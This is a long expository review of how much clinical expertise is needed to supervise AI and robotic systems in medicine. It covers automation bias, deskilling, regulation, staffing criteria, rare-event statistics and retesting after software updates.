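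*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that, given the results on stitching, the question is now where autonomy is safe rather than whether it is useful. It suggests starting with tasks such as moving the camera, which reduce the surgeon's workload without replacing surgical judgement. The review of chest surgery is more cautious. It predicts that breathing movements and the nearness of the great vessels will delay autonomy there, and calls for fail-safe mechanisms that work in real time.

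These views are more compatible than they seem. A robot could stitch better than most surgeons long before it could handle an unexpected bleed, so any claim that robots outperform surgeons needs to specify the task. If robots become good enough at avoiding injuries, patients might do better with them even when rescue is slower. The criteria discussed later address how to weigh fewer injuries against slower rescue.

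### Who would license a robot surgeon?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, which Yang and colleagues describe as the responsibility of medical societies. A robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be both a device and a practitioner. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the safety of the robot's design, and the medical profession could license the robot much as it licenses human surgeons. Lee and colleagues also want medical societies to work with regulators and engineers to decide how to evaluate such robots, and they call for rules of surgical practice at each level of autonomy.

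The present regulatory system was not designed for a technician supervising such a robot. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", because a surgeon directly and continuously controls them all. Lee and colleagues point out that this description no longer fits the robots at levels 2 and 3. Of the 49 robots they reviewed, 44 reached the market, mostly without clinical tests, by a route that requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A series of small changes can then produce a very different machine that nobody has tested on patients.

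The stricter route, which Sedasys went through, would require better evidence but cost much more. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which companies spent an average of $94 million to bring a device to market that way, compared with $31 million by the easier route. The higher cost could keep out small companies, along with some robots for less common operations.

Licensing the robot would not settle what skills its human supervisor needs. Yang and colleagues expect specialists to move towards diagnosis and decision-making as robots take over the manual work, and warn that basic surgical skills may decline. A surgeon who has spent ten years mostly watching robots may be badly prepared to open an abdomen in a hurry. A rule that requires a surgeon nearby should also require that surgeon to operate by hand regularly.

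## Can a less expert person notice when the AI is wrong?

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. A phlebotomist watches three blood-drawing robots, a therapist corrects an AI outline, and a single radiologist reads a mammogram that software has rated low-risk. To catch a mistake, the person has to notice that something is wrong, know the right answer, and be willing to overrule the machine.

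Noticing that something is wrong, knowing the right answer and overruling the software are separate abilities. A nurse may see that a heart scan looks odd without knowing what it shows, and a junior doctor may know the answer but defer to the software anyway. Errors are also easier to notice in some tasks than in others. Anyone can see that a robot has failed to draw blood, but a person has to be able to read mammograms to tell that software has misread one.

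Someone who can notice an AI's errors but not correct them is still useful if they call for help instead of overruling the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a technician objects to 30 of those but also to 95 of the 950 correct results. About three quarters of the objections are mistaken, so replacing the AI's answer with the technician's each time would add 95 errors and remove at most 30. If the technician instead referred those 125 cases to a specialist, the specialist could correct 30 of the 50 errors without reviewing the other 875 cases.

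### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

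| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap between the groups matters more for staffing. The least experienced readers were less than three percentage points behind the most experienced when the suggestion was right, but 26 points behind when it was wrong. If an AI were wrong in 5% of cases, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the least experienced readers and 80% for the most experienced. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy could easily conclude that its junior staff were nearly as good as its senior staff.

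The experiment probably exaggerates the danger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient's care depended on the readings in the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues also had no unaided readings for comparison, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

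*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, although nine people are too few to be sure.

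Bad advice from a person may be just as misleading. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Explaining the advice doesn't necessarily help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed a visual explanation.

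General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

All of these experiments tested doctors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. The best available evidence of how technicians would perform therefore comes from inexperienced doctors, who know more medicine than most technicians but may have less practice at the particular task.

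### Missing what the AI missed

An AI can also err by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that people search less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

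Omissions are also the main problem when AI gives written medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested AI systems on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

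A less expert person can notice an omission if the task has a fixed list of parts. For example, a nurse using guidance software can check whether all ten heart views are there. But nobody can list everything that advice on an unusual patient should contain, so a supervisor would have to know the medicine to notice what was missing.

### Does a human improve on the AI alone?

If people miss many of an AI's errors and sometimes reject its correct answers, a human check could make results worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pooled 106 experiments comparing humans, AI, and the two together. On average, humans with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When the human alone was better than the AI, adding the AI improved results by 0.46, but when the AI alone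 was better, adding the human worsened them by 0.54.

Medical studies have since found a similar pattern, though not everywhere. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher. *RareLens* (2026) reports a test of an AI system for rare diseases that measured how often the whole case was handled successfully. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled studies of CT scans, but only three tested doctors with AI.

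| Study and measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| RareLens, complete success | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| CT fracture review, share of fractures found | 83% | 88% | 89% |

Wu and colleagues studied why doctors fall short of the AI they use. They gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, some with access to GPT-5.4 and some without. The physicians did better with AI but still scored below the leading models alone. Transcripts showed that they often left out good recommendations from the AI. Plans that included all of these recommendations would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's answers, because the physicians and the AI made different mistakes.

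In that study, doctors' main failing was ignoring good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The scoring probably exaggerated this failing, because it often counted a step as missing when the doctor had implied it but not written it down. A staffing rule that relies on human judgement still has to deal with both failings, and a warning not to trust the machine could reduce automation bias but lead people to ignore more good advice.

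Less expert people often gain the most from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that AI raised the share of fractures doctors detected from 73% to 87%, and by 21 percentage points among junior clinicians. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after seeing AI advice. Their score doubled on cases outside their field, and they made very few harmful changes. But less expert people also have the most to lose when the AI is wrong, so the case for relying on them depends heavily on how often that happens.

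These comparisons cover only reading images and giving advice, often on written cases. They are also too small to show whether human checks prevent rare disasters, a benefit that might justify a small loss of average accuracy. But where an AI is clearly better than the available staff at interpreting something, requiring them to approve or change each result could harm patients. The staff would be more useful checking that the image belongs to the right patient and is good enough to read.

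### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skill?

People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps, which they used on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

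Before the introduction, endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a precancerous polyp) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The mix of patients may also have changed, and the researchers did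 not know why 37% of patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. In randomised trials, such software generally increases detection, so one would expect a higher figure. Either the endoscopists had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

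Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
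|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, though growing experience over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

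Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be temporary. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill, since people with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to find polyps within three months. But the Japanese endoscopists also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their detection did not decline. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a real possibility, but current evidence does not establish it.

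### The specialist who is there for emergencies

The colonoscopy studies measured a skill that endoscopists were still using every day. A hospital that keeps a specialist only for emergencies takes a bigger risk, because the specialist, like a surgeon who mostly watches robots, may hardly use the skill at all. Anaesthetists, for example, practise managing airways mainly in routine operations. If machines and technicians took over those cases, an anaesthetist on call for a whole floor might see more emergencies than before but have far less practice at managing airways, and after some years might no longer have a specialist's skill.

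Trainees are a harder problem because they have no old skill to fall back on. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better without it than they had been at the start. This is only weak evidence that using AI didn't improve their own skill, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. But if trainees do learn less with AI, a hospital would not find out until it needed them to work alone.

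The skills worth the trouble of protecting are those that someone may need within minutes and that no machine can perform, such as opening an airway or stopping a bleed. Spotting polyps without software is not worth the same trouble, because if the software breaks down, a clinic can postpone the day's colonoscopies or accept a somewhat lower detection rate.

### Price's case against relying on the clinician

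The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization nevertheless recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that this asks too much of the individual clinician. According to Michigan Law, Price thinks clinicians are often unavailable, ineffective or both.

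The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* argues that many clinicians know little about how AI fails, and that automation bias would affect them even if they knew more. They are also busy, especially in poorly funded hospitals, which depend most on clinicians to catch errors because they are the least able to test AI systems themselves. Some faults are hard to notice while treating a patient. Price gives the example of software that learned to detect pneumonia partly from features of the hospital where it was developed, and then failed at other hospitals.

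A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports Price's argument. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation, which Sánchez describes, covered 38,455 hospital stays. The program missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it very hard to tell how badly the program performed overall.

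In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the long term, Price wants regulators to test whether AI systems work on their own in places with little medical expertise, and experts to check random samples of the systems' output. Price argues that this would widen access to care, because the places that most need AI have the fewest people to supervise it.

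One objection to removing the clinician is that nobody left would know the patient. Price's own abstract describes the human in the loop as someone who "presumably knows the patient". That knowledge can matter even when the AI reads a scan correctly. For example, a normal chest X-ray does not rule out cancer in a smoker. The American Medical Informatics Association wants to keep human oversight of health AI, but agrees that oversight is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with relevant expertise have the power to act at the right points.

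The reply is much stronger for some procedures than for others. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms has usually never met the women, so replacing that radiologist would lose expertise but little personal knowledge. Personal knowledge matters more when a patient is sedated or has unexplained symptoms, but the person who knows that patient best may be a nurse who has just spent 20 minutes with them. Without checking the AI's reading, the nurse can report what the AI can't see, such as new pain or a symptom missing from the referral. The nurse can also have the authority to stop the process until a doctor has looked. Price's limited roles could include both tasks, so hospitals can accept much of the argument without leaving the patient's care entirely to the AI.

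### Can better supervision be designed?

Van de Sande and two colleagues, whose commentary is summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, list four things a clinician needs for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Several remedies are meant to provide one or more of these, but few have direct evidence in medicine, so the case for most rests on inference from related studies.

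Alarms help people notice a problem when a sensor can measure it independently of the AI's decision. A fall in blood oxygen triggers an alarm regardless of why the AI chose the dose. A misread scan triggers no alarm, though a second AI could check whether it disagrees with the first. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, but the gains depended on a strong model being the final reviewer. An alarm also helps only if someone responds correctly, which the abandoned Sedasys alarm study was meant to measure.

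A forced second look requires the person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This makes any disagreement visible and stops the person from simply drifting towards the AI's answer. Doctors can still change a correct answer to a wrong one afterwards, as some did in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026). Doctors there generally improved whether they saw the AI's advice during their reasoning or after it, so the order may matter less than expected. The method also saves little time, and it doesn't help a technician who can't make the judgement alone.

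Planted test cases are the most promising remedy for image reading. The hospital slips images with known AI errors into the normal workload, records whether the reader catches them, and removes them before they can affect anyone's care. This directly measures how well the reader catches AI errors, which ordinary audits can hardly do because real errors are so rare. The test needs a fair number of cases. A reader who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 44% to 97%, while catching 40 of 50 would narrow the range to 66% to 90%. The planted errors must also resemble the AI's real ones, or readers will learn to spot the fakes.

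Hospitals cannot block a real patient's airway to train or test staff, so live procedures need simulation. It lets a team practise rare emergencies and lets a hospital test whether an on-call specialist can still manage one. Simulations should include wrong AI advice presented with confidence, because the 20-hour AI course did not stop physicians from following bad advice. A hospital could also schedule days without AI to maintain everyday skills, but the Polish centres had such days, and detection fell on them. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform unaided, which would at least show whether the schedule was working.

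Limiting how many cases each supervisor covers gives them time to think and, in a live procedure, time to reach the patient. Indirect evidence for such limits comes from anaesthesia, where patients did somewhat worse when one anaesthesiologist covered more operations at once. Nobody knows the right limit for image reading, but a hospital could find it by gradually raising the workload until readers begin to miss more of the planted errors. The limit may well be lower for less experienced readers, which would reduce the savings from employing them.

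## What criteria should set the level of expertise, and how much evidence is enough?

Planted errors and simulated emergencies can show how well a person supervises an AI, but not what score is good enough. A technician who misses one AI error in five might be acceptable in a clinic that photographs the same patients' retinas every year, but would be unacceptable where a missed error can stop someone's breathing. The expertise required depends on facts about the procedure and the patients who need it, most of which a hospital can measure.

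### Six criteria and their tests

| Criterion | Test | Result that favours having a specialist close by |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the worst outcome | List what has gone wrong in past cases and simulations, and note the worst lasting harm | Death or permanent injury |
| Frequency of rescue | Count how often anyone had to step in to prevent lasting harm, as a share of all cases | Rescues are common, or so rare that operators get no practice |
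| Minutes available | Run unannounced drills, at night too, and time them from the start of the problem to effective treatment | The slower drills take longer than a patient could survive |
| Whether the operator can detect failure | Plant AI errors or simulate faults, and count how many the operator notices | Operators miss many, and no independent alarm catches them |
| How well staff can select patients | Check how many past rescues involved patients whom the selection rules had rated low-risk | Most of them |
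| What patients get if no specialist is available | Follow eligible patients who were turned away or delayed | They soon get a specialist elsewhere and come to little harm |

The first criteria should be how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could happen. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, but it does so slowly, so the eye specialist can be in another town. A blocked airway can kill within minutes, so somebody on site must be able to open it. The other four criteria help decide whether that person has to be a specialist.

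The time test has to cover every step of the response. A specialist three minutes' walk away may be too late to help, because someone must first notice the problem, decide to call and get through, and the specialist must then work out what has happened. The slow drills matter more than the average time. If one drill in ten takes too long, a specialist on the rota is effectively absent one time in ten.

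When emergencies are rare, a specialist's presence is less valuable per patient, but technicians also get little practice at handling them. If 1 patient in 2,000 needs rescue, a technician who does 500 procedures a year will face a real emergency about once every four years. Regular simulation could provide some of the missing practice, and a hospital that relies on technicians for rescue would have to pay for it.

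Tests of how well people catch errors should take place on ordinary busy shifts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists time pressure, high caseloads and interruptions among the things that make harm from misread head scans more likely. A technician who catches most planted errors in a quiet training room may catch far fewer at the end of a long worklist.

### What published frameworks cover

Regulators already have ways of grading the risk of medical software. The best known comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work together. It sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV, as *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* sets out:

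| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

"Critical" covers conditions that need accurate or timely action to avoid death or long-term disability. According to *Regulating cancer risk prediction*, a paper on Canadian law, one sign of critical use is that the makers intend the software for specialised, trained users. This is sensible for grading a product but circular for deciding staffing, because a hospital can't determine whether it needs a specialist from a scale that already depends on the user's training.

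Other schemes work similarly. The European Union's Rule 11 puts diagnostic software in the highest class if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm (*Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*). The rule also singles out software that monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. The engineering standard IEC 62304 has three classes, based on the worst injury a software error could cause after accounting for other safeguards (*Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices*). *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* proposes four tiers and reserves the top one for direct or time-critical actions.

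These schemes cover severity and, to some extent, time, but none accounts for how often patients need rescue or what happens to people who go untreated. That is a minor fault in a system for deciding how closely to examine a product before it goes on sale, but it means a risk class can't determine who should be present during a procedure. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* similarly finds that existing frameworks don't clearly define how human oversight should change as AI becomes more autonomous. A dental scheme, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, at least separates risk from autonomy, because risk also depends on how invasive and reversible the procedure is and how vulnerable the patient is.

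Anaesthesia has something closer to a staffing rule. Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health* reproduces the principle that staff should be able to rescue a patient from one level of sedation deeper than they intended. Someone giving moderate sedation must be able to manage deep sedation, and someone giving deep sedation, general anaesthesia. For propofol, the American Society of Anesthesiologists says patients should receive the care appropriate to deep sedation even when the team intends only moderate sedation.

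This principle would transfer well to other procedures because it bases the required skill on what could happen, not just what the team has planned. Someone supervising a blood-drawing robot would need to know how to look after a patient who faints, and someone supervising a gallbladder robot would need to know how to stop a bleed. The principle's weakness is that it sets the same requirement for a city hospital and a remote clinic, regardless of what care the clinic's patients would otherwise get.

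### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people are eligible for a procedure that finds and treats a dangerous disease. All the figures here are invented to show the method.

One in 2,000 treated patients needs rescue. A specialist on site saves 98% of those patients, a specialist on call saves 94%, and a technician with AI saves 85%. An untreated patient has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying of the missed disease. There are too few specialists, so a rule requiring one on site leaves 20% of patients untreated. A specialist on call can cover more patients, so a rule requiring only on-call cover leaves 2% untreated. Technicians can treat everyone.

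| Arrangement | Patients treated | Need rescue | Die after failed rescue | Die untreated | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on site | 80,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Technician with AI, no specialist | 100,000 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Specialist on call | 98,000 | 49 | 2.9 | 1 | 3.9 |

The procedure is safest under the on-site rule, but total deaths are also highest. Nearly all of those deaths happen outside the hospital that follows the rule, so they are easy to overlook.

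The result depends on the share of patients the rule leaves untreated, *u*. If specialists treated all 100,000 patients, one would die, and if nobody received treatment, 50 would die. Deaths under the on-site rule are therefore 1 × (1 − *u*) + 50 × *u*, or 1 + 49*u*. This equals the 7.5 deaths under technicians working alone when *u* = 6.5/49, or about 13%. The rule saves more lives than technicians working alone if it leaves fewer than 13% of patients untreated, and more than on-call cover if it leaves fewer than 6% untreated.

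If the missed disease killed 1 in 10,000 untreated patients instead of 1 in 2,000, deaths would fall to 2.8 under the on-site rule and 3.1 with on-call cover, and stay at 7.5 with technicians alone. The on-site rule would go from worst to best, and it would beat technicians alone unless it left more than 72% of patients untreated. The danger of going without the procedure can therefore matter as much as anything that happens during it, but a trial of the device would not normally measure that danger.

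The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. If technicians replace specialists everywhere, about five more people die among the 80,000 who would have had a specialist, and between eight and nine fewer die among the 20,000 who would have had nothing. A country can avoid this trade if specialists keep treating the 80,000 and technicians treat only the others. Total deaths would then be 2.3, the lowest of any arrangement here. A single rule for every hospital rules out this option. Under a mixed rule, however, hospitals with enough specialists could use technicians anyway because they cost less, so permission might have to depend on local waiting times or distance.

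Good patient selection also helps. Suppose the riskiest tenth of patients account for half of all rescues, and staff can identify them in advance. If on-site specialists treat that tenth and technicians treat everyone else, about 4.3 people die. That is slightly more than with on-call cover, but this arrangement needs specialists for only 10,000 patients.

The example counts only deaths. A real decision would also have to account for injuries, the harm of waiting, and cost. It would need a range for each figure instead of a single value, because the figures would be uncertain, especially the rescue rates.

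### How many uneventful cases are enough?

A hospital that has treated 500 patients without a disaster has some evidence that its arrangement is safe, but the rarer the disaster, the weaker that evidence is.

If the true risk is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing no events in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find the highest risk that is still consistent with a clean record. Excluding a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 99% one-sided confidence takes about 4,600 patients without an event, because a clean record of that length would have less than a 1% chance of occurring at that risk. At 95% confidence it takes about 3,000. This is the basis of the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper limit on the risk at about 3/*n* after no events in *n* patients. For the hospital with 500 patients, the limit is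 about 1 in 167.

Common harms are much easier to rule out. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of the first seven patients loses hearing, they can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%.

A record can also show no harm because nobody looked for it properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Some harms also occur without the new arrangement. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients, enough that finding no liver problems would rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected some of these patients to have liver problems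 even without the drug, so they added comparison groups.

A study that allows for an event needs more patients to show the same limit with the same confidence. In the abandoned follow-up study of Sedasys, the automated sedation machine, the FDA would have accepted at most one rescue by an anaesthetist among 7,430 patients. That result would have shown with 99% confidence that no more than 1 patient in 1,000 needed such a rescue.

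If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be 7.43 rescues on average among 7,430 patients. The chance of one or none would be about 0.5% (0.06% for none and 0.44% for exactly one). A two-sided 99% confidence interval leaves 0.5% at each end, so after one rescue its upper limit would be 1 in 1,000. The number of patients therefore fits the standard the agency set.

This standard would have protected patients well from a bad arrangement, but it could easily have rejected a good one. The table shows the chance of at most one rescue, and the chance of passing would have been slightly lower because a single rescue caused by poor training also meant failure.

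| True rate of rescue by an anaesthetist | Chance of at most one rescue in 7,430 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 29% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% |

A team three times as safe as the limit would have failed about seven times in ten, and the anaesthetist would then have had to stay. A larger study could have passed more safe teams without making it easier for unsafe ones to pass. With about 18,600 patients and up to eight rescues allowed, a team at the limit would still pass only 0.5% of the time, but a team with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 would pass about 83% of the time. Whether it is worth enrolling the extra patients depends on how burdensome a needless restriction would be.

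A limit of 1 rescue in 1,000 patients is harder to defend than the statistics. If every rescued patient would otherwise have died, that rate would mean 100 deaths per 100,000 patients, twice as many as with no treatment in the invented example. The true number would probably be far lower, because propofol wears off quickly and an anaesthetist may step in early, but a hospital planning to work without an anaesthetist would need to know it. The limit should be based on a comparison with what patients would otherwise get rather than on a round number.

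Counting deaths can require more patients than anyone could study. In the invented example, technicians do better than the on-site rule if fewer than 10.8 of every 100,000 patients die. Proving that with 99% confidence would take about 43,000 patients without a single death. Technicians with the assumed rate of 7.5 deaths per 100,000 would have only a 4% chance of achieving this, even though they are better than the rule.

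It is more practical to use ordinary records to measure how often patients need rescue and simulations to measure how often teams succeed. A hospital would need about 80,000 patients to accumulate 40 real rescues, but it can simulate 40 in a few weeks. If teams succeeded in 34 of those simulations (85%), the true success rate could still be anywhere from 70% to 94%. With 170 successes in 200, the range would narrow to between 79% and 90%. Teams may perform differently on a mannequin than on a patient, so a sensible hospital would check the simulated results against whatever real rescues occur.

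All these calculations also assume that patients' outcomes are independent, which they aren't when the same few people treat the patients. Results in the main Sedasys trial differed greatly between its eight sites. Ten thousand patients treated by three excellent teams would show very little about a fourth team, so a study should include many teams of the kind that will use the machine.

### Compared with whom, and how much worse?

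Most trials of technicians using AI have looked at common outcomes, such as whether a scan is usable. The researchers want to show that the new arrangement is no worse, but finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a very small trial can miss even a large difference. They therefore set a non-inferiority margin in advance and check whether even the worse end of the confidence interval stays within it.

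A narrower margin requires a much larger trial. Suppose specialists and technicians both get usable scans from 95% of patients. To have an 80% chance of success, a trial would need about 300 patients per group with a margin of five percentage points, and about 7,500 with a margin of one point. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to choose a wide margin, and readers should ask what it would mean for patients. Five more unusable scans per 100 may be a nuisance if patients can come back the next day, but five more missed cancers per 100 would be much more serious.

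For rare harms, a margin set in percentage points can be far too loose. A margin of one percentage point for deaths would permit 1,000 extra deaths per 100,000 patients. A relative margin can be too tight to test. If one patient in 100,000 dies under a specialist's care, a relative margin of 20% would allow one extra death per 500,000 patients, a difference no trial could detect.

A non-inferiority margin also means little until someone decides what to compare the new arrangement with. In the invented example, there are 7.5 deaths per 100,000 patients with technicians, 1 with a specialist on site, and 50 with no treatment. Technicians are therefore plainly inferior to a specialist but far better than no treatment. A hospital that has specialists should use the first comparison, and a district that has none should use the second. A trial could measure both by including sites of each kind.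 If it uses only one comparator, the approval should apply only where patients would otherwise get that comparator.

Researchers should also compare each new arrangement with the original comparator, at least on stored cases, and not only with the arrangement before it. If the test allows each update of an AI system to detect up to two percentage points fewer cancers than the previous version, five updates could each pass and together lower detection by ten points.

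### When the software changes

A trial tests one version of the software with one group of people, and an update can make the result out of date even if it makes the software more accurate. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the staff catch 30, leaving 20. An update halves the errors to 25, but these look so plausible that the staff catch only two, leaving 23.

International guidance covers part of the problem. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that IMDRF added a reminder to the final version of *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) that developers should reassess a product's risks as they update it. How much to retest is a matter of judgement. For instance, when the makers of Sedasys changed the machine after its laboratory tests, FDA accepted an assessment that the tests did not need repeating.

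Repeating a study of 7,430 patients after every update is out of the question. A unit that treats 2,000 patients a year and updates its software every three months would treat only 500 with each version. The amount of retesting should therefore depend on what the update could affect:

- After any update, the hospital or the developer can run the new version on a fixed set of stored cases, including the ones that earlier versions got wrong.
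- If the update changes the alarms, the display or the kinds of error the software makes, the staff should repeat the planted-error or simulation tests.
- If the update changes what the machine does to a patient, such as how it sets a dose, the specialist should move closer again until the new version has its own record.

*ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for software that coordinates care, for example by finding nursing-home places for patients. The software is given autonomy separately for each task, version and hospital unit. If near-misses, delays or other warning signs increase, it automatically loses some autonomy and people take over the remaining work. Even at the highest level of autonomy, it can take only low-risk administrative actions. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) also proposes widening a system's permissions only as evidence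 accumulates and supervising it at every stage.

Such schemes depend on having people to fall back on. A hospital can't return sedation to anaesthetists it no longer employs. Before it reduces specialist cover, it should know who would take over if an update went wrong, and how soon they could start.

### Flying with fewer pilots

Aviation has faced a very similar question. Aircraft makers want airlines to be able to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. The sleeping pilot would be much like a specialist who is on site but not in the room. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this arrangement. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is as safe as having two pilots on duty.

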